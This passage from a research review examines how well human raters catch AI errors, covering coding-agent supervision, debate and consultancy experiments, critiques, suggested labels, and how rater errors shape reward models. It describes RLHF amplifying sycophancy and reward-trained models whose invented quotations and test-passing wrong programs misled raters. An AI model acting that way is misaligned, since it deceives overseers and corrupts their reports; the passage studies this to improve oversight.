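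The function "common" returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a repeated element. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1]. Someone who just reads the line will probably think it is fine, but trying this example reveals the error.

A follow-up in which ten programmers thought aloud supports this. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. For correct assertions, people took about the same time whether they were right or wrong.

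Mean confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the programmers were right or wrong. This similarity is partly to be expected, because with a d′ of 0.62, even an ideal rater's confidence would have a type 2 area of only about 0.60. The ratings are not probabilities, but for these programmers to be well calibrated, a 4 would have to mean "about 60% sure", and few people would use it that way.

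Plain-language comments explaining the assertions did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. When comments left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3%, significantly lower than with exact comments and also below the 62.7% for assertions with no comment. Yet people were more confident with these incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99), just as long explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy.

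### Programmers supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a more realistic job. Each used an AI agent to complete six small Python tasks, and could read, run and edit the code or question the agent before handing it in. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

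They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. That percentage alone doesn't measure whether confidence tracked success, since a person who always answers 5 would be highly confident in every failure. But mean confidence was only slightly higher after successes than after failures, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

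The 39% is close to a hit rate, but calculating d′ also requires a false-alarm rate, which is how often people "fixed" code that was already correct. Dissanayake and colleagues included correct tasks but did not report this rate. If participants had wrongly changed 5% of the correct solutions, d′ would be about 1.4. At 20% it would be about 0.6, and at 39% it would be zero. A future study would have to define a false alarm in this setting. The definition should include rewriting working code because it seems wrong, but not testing the code and then leaving it alone.

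Time was a better guide to success than confidence was. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of this gap must be time spent repairing the code after finding the defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness have a similar problem, since someone who has just found a bug will naturally feel thorough. These ratings averaged 4.14 for successes and 3.49 for failures, and they were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught, but people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

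Most failures did not come from a lack of checking. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each silent defect through the stages of review:

| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
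| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two through a general check and through reading the code. The largest drop came between checking at all and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up customers' charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to "check" its work would reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider what could go wrong with refunds.

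Participants fixed far fewer silent defects when the flaw was harder to think of. They fixed 75% in the refund task, but only 8% in a task where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Their mean confidence was 4.50 in the refund task and 4.08 in the class task. A study using only one of these tasks would have reported either fairly good oversight or almost none.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice, suspicion or better-chosen tests could each explain the improvement. A visible failure just beforehand may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. However, the second group included only six people, and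 overall the success rate was about the same before a visible failure as after one. Even if the effect is real, we can't tell without a false-alarm rate whether a failure helps people see flaws or just makes them suspicious of everything.

### When confidence is informative

People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in a different task, judging whether images offered as legal evidence were real photographs or AI-generated. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), laypeople could not do this reliably, but their accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7 on a seven-point scale. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.20, which is large but smaller than for any of the AI models in the same test. The exact size of the gap depends on how one converts the confidence scale into probabilities.

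The people's errors clustered on certain kinds of image and certain image generators, so some of their insight may have been knowledge of which images are easy to judge. When an image is obviously artificial, people can tell that they have noticed something. A programmer who has not thought of refunds has no comparable signal that anything is missing.

### What expertise adds

Studies disagree about whether knowledgeable people are better judges. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who expected to do well in a subject had an area under the curve of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the rest, but the data did not show a real difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate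 programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

A medical study compared groups that differed far more. In an experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. For laypeople, explanations written by a language model raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both changes are on the same scale, the explanations help laypeople on balance only when the AI is right more than 62% of the time. Experienced primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it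 more.

Xu explains this by arguing that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, whereas novices treat its explanation as part of the evidence. This would also explain the null result of Steyvers and colleagues, because their "experts" were people who thought they would get more than half the questions right, and few of them probably knew enough to notice an error in the reasoning. Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, a problem covered in the next section.

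Experts can miss errors in a model's answer if they don't apply their expertise. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. A summary by epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with each error, which implies a sample of only about 20. The hit rate of one-third could mean that the errors were hard to see or that the physicians skimmed, which is tempting when a draft is fluent, especially if it is meant to save time.

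Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word in such a note often makes no sense in context, and a clinician who was in the room can compare the text with what was said. Experts are also good at finding errors in ordinary medical documents. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, radiologists did as well as the model DeepSeek-R1, which detected 83% to 94% of errors, depending on the dataset. The model did better than non-radiologists and non-physicians.

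According to the same review, omissions in clinical notes may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise what is missing. The difficulty depends on what the reader can compare the text with. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, one of the incorrect assertions, for the function "any_int", left out the requirement that all the inputs be integers. Three-quarters of the programmers rejected it, the second-highest rate among the five functions in the table. The function's documentation included the requirement, so they could check the conditions one by one and see that one was missing.

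## What debate, critiques and AI suggestions do to raters' judgement

A rater who can't check an answer alone can get help from an AI system, which might argue for an answer, criticise it or propose a label. Such help can raise the rater's sensitivity, but it can also move only the criterion, or raise confidence without improving accuracy.

### One advocate or two

In a debate, two advocates defend opposing answers to a question, and the rater, called the judge, decides which is right. Researchers proposed supervising AI this way in 2018, on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, defends one answer. They assign that answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time.

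In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Advocates who could read the stories supported their arguments with short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Nineteen people, mostly members of a university debating team, served as both advocates and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advocates.

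| Setting | Accuracy | Wrong consultants rejected | Right consultants rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | 74% | 60% | About 12% | 1.43 | +0.46 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 87% | 26% | 1.77 | −0.24 |
| Human debate | 84% | – | – | 1.41 | – |
| AI debate | 78% | – | – | 1.09 | – |

For consultancy, the flaw used to calculate d′ and c is a consultant defending the wrong answer. The 12% is calculated from the overall accuracy, assuming half the human consultants defended the right answer. For debate, d′ is calculated with the formula for choices between two outputs and assumes no order bias.

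Judges' accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with human debate than with human consultancy. Judges leaned towards believing human consultants, but this bias explains little of the gap, because with a neutral criterion and the same d′ they would have been right 76% of the time. Hearing a second advocate should account for the rest, since a judge who assesses single arguments with a d′ of 1.43 should choose correctly between two independent arguments of that kind 84% of the time. Debaters may therefore not have made each other's arguments any easier to assess, and hearing one argument from each side may have been enough. The amount of text doesn't explain the gain, because a consultant could write as much per round as both debaters combined.

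*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate. Its 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. By the same calculation, judges who are right 78% of the time with consultancy should be right at least 86% of the time with debate.

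GPT-4's debates in the earlier study don't fit this pattern. Judges' d′ with GPT-4 consultants predicts 89% accuracy in debate, but their accuracy was only 78%. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying, so judges often caught its lies under questioning, but stayed suspicious of honest consultants when they found no lie. In debates, GPT-4 rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments, and 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in its earlier quotes.

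The judges' mistakes suggest how debate raises sensitivity. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the errors in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74%. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but often fails to. In 46% of the errors in human debates, and 67% of those in GPT-4-Turbo debates, the advocate for the right answer had used the evidence poorly.

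### How sure judges were

Judges in the 2023 study stated a probability for each answer after every round and could end the session whenever they liked. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge chose to continue.

The logarithmic rule rewards honest probabilities, and the penalty discourages judges from continuing when they expect to learn little. Judges' average scores determined their rank on a leaderboard but not their pay, which was hourly.

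Judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average, better than the −1 they would have got by giving each answer a probability of 50% and stopping at once. Average scores were below −1 in the other three settings (−1.16 for AI consultancy, −1.20 for AI debate and −1.24 for human consultancy), even though judges there were right 74% to 80% of the time.

The penalty accounts for most or all of the shortfall, because these sessions lasted about four rounds, which lowered the judge's score by 0.15 to 0.20. Overconfidence also lowered scores. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always says 74% would average −0.83 before the penalty, while an equally accurate judge who always says 95% would average −1.18. After four rounds, even the well-calibrated judge would do no better than the coin. The low scores therefore don't mean that judges learned nothing.

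Calibration error was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Part of this gap may come from sample size, since small samples inflate calibration error and there were 154 debates but only 96 consultancies. In every setting, judges were overconfident when they reported more than 90% confidence. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

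Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates. The form may have contributed, because it did not accept confidence above 95%. Judges were also right more often when they were more confident. In debates where they only read the transcript, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of these were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that about 77% of the remaining verdicts were right. These figures give an area under the type 2 ROC curve of about 0.68. An ideal judge with the same accuracy would reach roughly 0.84, but using a single cutoff understates the area for real judges.

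Accuracy in debates also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers pooled up to six verdicts from different judges on a question and weighted them by confidence. Many of the errors were therefore not shared across the verdicts on a question, although it is unclear how many came from the judges and how many from weak arguments in particular debates.

### Claims on which people already have a view

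The judges of the science-fiction questions had no opinion beforehand. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used factual claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Judges said whether a claim was true, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

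The small change under consultancy hides a large shift in judges' criterion. The published results give accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, which makes it possible to compare judges' verdicts with the consultant's position before and after they heard it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagrees with a consultant who is wrong | 61% | 37% |
| Judge disagrees with a consultant who is right | 38% | 16% |
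| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| c | +0.01 | +0.66 |

Judges became much readier to agree with the consultant, and hardly any better at telling whether the consultant was right. Debate did raise sensitivity. If judges had no general lean towards "true" or "false", their d′ rose from 0.67 to 1.05. (These figures pool judges with different criteria, which usually makes d′ look smaller than it is.)

Confidence changed in different directions as well. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Since the score depends partly on accuracy, it helps to compare it with the score of someone who was equally accurate and always stated that accuracy as their confidence:

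| | Brier score | Score for always stating one's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

A little over half of the improvement with debate came from better accuracy, and the rest from better confidence ratings. Consultancy lowered judges' scores almost entirely by making their confidence ratings worse. Even after debate, judges would have scored better if they had given their confidence as 70% every time.

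Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, so debate took judges from slightly worse than this to slightly better, and consultancy left them much worse. But the comparison depends on what the judges meant by their ratings. They gave a verdict and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and Rahman and colleagues treated these ratings as probabilities when plotting them against accuracy. A judge who says "true" with a confidence of 20 probably means "I'm not very sure", but a probability of 20% would mean an 80% chance that the verdict is wrong. If many judges used the low end of the scale this way, their Brier scores are too high.

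The comparison between debate and consultancy also has a design flaw. All the judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Practice and selection may therefore have helped the debate group. But the two groups started with similar accuracy, so these advantages could explain the difference only if they made judges better at using the arguments.

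### Rhetoric and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway a judge. The researchers had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four devices: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to facts stated at the start. The side using the device sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate without seeing the story.

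On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when it used a device and 50% when its opponent did, and the 8.6 points are half of that difference. Without devices, the first side won 71% of verdicts. Compared with that figure, the devices helped the second speaker considerably and the first speaker not at all, but the 71% is uncertain because only 72 people judged debates without devices.

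The researchers also selected debates in which the devices worked. They tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if the device moved at least one judge towards the debater using it and moved none away. So ordinary debaters who pad their arguments might gain less.

A rhetorical device that helps whichever side uses it shifts the judges' criterion regardless of which side is right. Because both sides used the devices equally often, accuracy was about 51% with or without them. The judges were close to guessing even without the devices, which is a more serious problem than the 8.6-point effect. For a judge who is normally right 84% of the time, a similar shift would raise accuracy to about 89% when the truthful side used the device and lower it to about 78% when the other side did.

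Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker in 63% of the debates where the first speaker was right and 59% of those where the first speaker was wrong. The two-alternative formula gives a sensitivity (d′) of (0.332 − 0.228)/√2, or 0.07, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.25. The criterion is −0.28, a moderate bias towards the first speaker.

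This lean may come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order. The truthful side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story. If the two stories in which the truth came first were the easy ones, the same figures would appear without any order bias. The low d′ also averages over very different cases, since judges of the hardest story were systematically misled and judges of the easiest did fairly well.

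A developer who kept only the confident verdicts would have gained nothing, because the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. This is roughly what to expect from people with almost no sensitivity. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have sided with the debater using the device (p = 0.048).

Judges were poor at noticing the devices. After giving their verdict, 55% reported biased argument in debates that contained a device and 49% in debates that did not, which gives a d′ of 0.17. The 30% who correctly named the side using the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a device may lead people to discount the argument. But because judges were asked after the verdict, they may instead have been more willing to call a side biased once they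 had rejected it. Judges who correctly named the side using the device were no more accurate about the culprit.

### Why the debate studies disagree

Debate judges were right 84% and 88% of the time in the science-fiction studies, 70% on COVID-19 claims and about 52% on the detective stories. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the evidence available to the judges. Every reader with unlimited time had agreed on the answers to the science-fiction questions, and a genuine quotation could often settle a question. In the detective debates, both sides had to stick to the same facts and could argue only about what those facts meant. The researchers had also chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty.

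The judges differed too. Those in the 2023 study learned the right answer after every session, and Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the 21 best of 30. Judges in the detective study had one practice round. That study had no consultancy group and no group that judged without reading arguments, so it can't show that debate is worse than the alternatives.

It also gave the device to only one side. If developers trained models to win debates, both sides could learn the same tricks, and the effects might cancel. When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. This is the best evidence that debate favours the correct answer, but it comes from stories with verifiable quotations. The researchers point out that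 without such quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it is right.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because a consultant who is wrong half the time gives judges no reason for trust, while a real AI model is usually right more often than that. *Confirmation bias*, which reports two experiments on overseeing AI models, argues that debate should have to beat "open consultancy", in which the model defends the answer it actually believes. According to the paper, no known published test as of 2025 had shown human judges doing better with any other method than with open consultancy from a modern model. Accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison, though, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 95% of the time will beat a debate judge's 88% without catching any mistakes.

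### Critiques and lists of things to check

An AI system can also help by writing a critique, a list of an output's possible faults. A critic's value depends on how many real flaws it finds and how often it reports flaws in sound outputs. A debate opponent is an extreme case. It argues against the other answer whether or not anything is wrong with it, so the judge can learn only from the quality of its objections, not from the fact that it objects.

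Critiques can make a rater more suspicious without improving their judgement. The earlier rater B would then behave like rater A, who has the same d′ of 1.10 but rejects more answers, both flawed and sound. A useful critic would bring new information. If a rater and a critic each have a d′ of 1.10 and make independent errors, a rater who weighs both sources properly reaches √(1.10² + 1.10²), or 1.56. With a neutral criterion, the rater would catch 78% of the flaws and reject 22% of the sound answers, compared with 71% and 29% alone. The gain shrinks if both miss the same fluent errors.

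The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested something similar to critiques. Its 192 participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people defer less to the model. Someone who began at 50% would have moved to about 74% confidence in the model's own answer after reading both arguments, and to about 83% without them.

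People who read both arguments also did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss on those it got right. This would be a gain in sensitivity to the model's errors, but the analysis was exploratory and overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were worse (0.376 against 0.329), probably because trusting a model that is right 75% of the time produces a low score. These two scores can safely be compared only with each other, since some versions of the Brier score add the errors for both answers, which doubles the result.

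In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 specialised questions, on topics such as surgery and contract law, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, about the same as GPT-4's 75%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI help also averaged 73%.

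The lists may even have lowered sensitivity. People who had them moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert, so the lists may have led people to pursue unhelpful points.

In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem safer. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not remove the effect. More time for checking therefore does not guarantee better judgement if the reviewer has already seen the model's answer.

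### Suggested labels

In many annotation projects, an AI proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Researchers call leaving a wrong label unchanged "undercorrection" and changing a right one "overcorrection", which in signal detection terms are a miss and a false alarm.

Overcorrection matters more as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong suggestions and spoils 5% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.90. If 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, the reviewer fixes 60 and spoils 45, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 85. If only 50 are wrong, the reviewer fixes 30 and spoils about 48, so the number of errors rises from 50 to about 68, even though the reviewer's d′ has not changed.

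In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Like productivity targets, the extra work may have raised the criterion, lowered d′ or both. A performance bonus had no consistent effect.

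Participants' attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week before the task, predicted their performance better than demographic characteristics did. Sceptics detected more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. Sceptics may simply have been readier to call any suggestion wrong (a lower criterion), which would also raise accuracy in a test where many suggestions were wrong and most people were too trusting. Even if sceptics are better at spotting errors, making reviewers more sceptical might not have the same effect, because the study did not assign attitudes at random.

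Suggested labels can also lead raters to make the same errors, which agreement between raters does not reveal. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that errors are more systematic when annotators start from suggestions than when they work unaided. A project can check for this by having some people label a random sample of the items without seeing the suggestions.

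## How raters' errors pass into models trained on preferences

A single wrong preference label hardly affects a trained model. A reward model is fitted to thousands of labels, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors that many raters share do not.

### Random errors

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but slips and inattention reverse a share ε of their labels at random. A label favours output A either because the rater preferred A and made no slip, or because the rater preferred B and did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

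(1 − ε) × σ(difference) + ε × (1 − σ(difference)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(difference),

where the difference is A's true reward minus B's. If ε is 20%, a reward model that ignores the slips will infer these differences:

| True difference | Labels for the better output, no slips | Labels for the better output, 20% reversed | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
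| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

The better output still gets the higher reward, but large differences shrink the most, and none can look larger than 1.39. This can matter because training maximises average reward. For example, one style of answer might be better than a plain one by 0.5 nine times out of ten and worse by 5 the rest of the time. Its true average advantage is −0.05, but the inferred average is +0.13, so training would favour it.

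Low sensitivity (a low β) does less damage, because it shrinks all differences in the same proportion. This has the same effect as strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a developer can offset it by weakening that penalty.

Random errors also raise the number of labels needed. If raters are right with probability *p*, the better output's average lead after *n* labels is *n*(2*p* − 1), while chance variation in the lead is about √*n*. For the lead to stand out equally well from chance, *n* has to grow in proportion to 1/(2*p* − 1)². This value is 4 at 75% accuracy, 100 at 55% and 625 at 52%, so raters who are 55% accurate must supply 25 times as many labels as raters who are 75% accurate. The approximation is best for close pairs. When one output is clearly better, the ratio is about 33 instead of 25.

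Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor, written as 1/(1 − 2ε)², for a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for reversed labels. The usual loss for a label favouring A is L(A), and L(B) is the loss if the label had favoured B. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

If 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), each label gets a weight of 1.33 in its stated direction and −0.33 in the opposite direction. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the true preference gets a weight of 1 and its reverse gets 0.

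To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true preferences, and then reversed 40% of the labels. The average score was 0.99 with clean labels. With noisy labels, it was 0.88 under ordinary training, 0.99 with the correction, and 0.83 with a popular alternative that treats each label as only probably right. The correction also helped on real human preferences from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. Assuming an ε of 10%, it raised a Llama 2 model's improvement in win rate over its starting point from 45.8% to 51.2%.

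The film-review test was ideal for the method because the errors were random and the researchers knew how many there were. In practice, a developer has to tune ε by trial and error. The formula also treats every pair as equally likely to have a reversed label, although raters make more mistakes on close pairs and may all make the same ones.

Random errors in labels can be hard to notice in a reward model's test scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on the helpful-harmless data after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy in predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. When half the labels were reversed, leaving them with no information,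 longer responses still tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels). This preference could not have come from the labels, so it must have come from the network or from chance patterns in the data.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. When half the training labels were reversed, the resulting model's picks scored no better than random ones on the reward model trained on clean labels. Its own scores for its picks still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising reward during training is therefore no evidence that outputs are improving.

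In this experiment, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, those with the smallest reward gaps, nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that real errors are therefore worse than random ones, since people are least sure about close pairs. But raters who guess on close pairs get half of them right, which would reverse only 15% of all labels. Raters would get every close pair wrong only if they were misled in the same direction.

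### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters also respond to a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a confident tone:

P(A chosen) = σ(β × quality difference + γ × feature difference).

A reward model trained on enough of these labels will learn the reward β × quality + γ × feature. In units of quality, the feature is worth γ/β. If γ is 0.3 for a confident tone, that tone is worth 0.3 units of quality when β is 1, and 1.5 units when β is 0.2.

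Both groups of raters would look equally biased in a test with equally good outputs, each picking the confident one 57% of the time. They differ when tone and quality conflict. If the plainer output is better by one unit, sensitive raters choose it 67% of the time and insensitive raters only 48%. More labels from the insensitive group could make a developer more certain of that group's preference for the worse output.

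Random guessing by raters does little to change the relative weight a reward model gives to quality and tone, because it weakens both signals about equally. Raters who rely on a cue when they guess can distort the model's weights. Suppose half the labels come from raters who respond only to quality and the other half from raters who respond only to length, equally strongly. For small differences, the reward model will give a unit of length the same weight as a unit of quality.

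Training then amplifies the bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so the result does not depend on small samples. Under these assumptions, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(*s* × reward), where *s* measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

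For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses another, the trained model will agree 29% of the time when *s* is 1, 65% when *s* is 4 and 97% when *s* is 10. A model that agrees 1% of the time before training reaches 7% when *s* is 4, so the raters' preference has less effect on a model that rarely makes the error.

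Under weak optimisation, whether a model shifts towards agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts. Agreeing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This confirms that the reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, but not that raters caused the difference in reward, since a reward model can misjudge responses that its raters would have judged correctly.

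One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This requires a detector that can recognise such agreement. A developer with this detector can correct the bias without better raters, but has to know about the bias first.

### Training a model that raters misjudge

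Wen and colleagues tested how this affects raters, using the two tasks described at the start, in which 35 people judged answers about long stories and 10 students judged programs. For the stories, they trained a model based on Llama 2 with two different rewards, one from human ratings of arguments about the same kind of story and the other from votes on an arena website. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. That reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other.

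The raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which:

| | Stories, reward from rated arguments | Stories, reward from arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
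| Rough d′ | 0.4 → −0.4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Rough c | 0 → +0.2 | +0.2 → +0.6 | −0.1 → +0.1 |

Raters approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although hardly more of them were correct. Lack of effort does not explain the raters' extra mistakes. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

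The last two rows are estimates, because the study does not report how often raters rejected correct outputs. The estimates assume that half the story answers and 35% of the programs were correct, which is close to the published figures where these exist. They also assume that the approval rates for wrong outputs are typical, although these rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reported rises in approval do not fit the estimates exactly, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

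That pattern is a large fall in sensitivity. In the first column, raters were wrong more than half the time after training, which suggests that the model's wrong answers had become more convincing than its right ones. There is less evidence that raters became more lenient. Even if a rater's standard stays the same, c rises by half the fall in d′ when flawed outputs start to look more like sound ones, because the midpoint between the curves moves. c rose by more than that only with the arena reward.

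The trained models' errors help explain the fall. On the stories, the model invented quotations and statistics, and it contradicted itself less often than before training. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. Incorrect ones often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training usually failed the first. In one case, the program that fooled the rater passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the earlier program, whose error was easy to see, passed 58%.

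When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. The misleading outputs therefore seem to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

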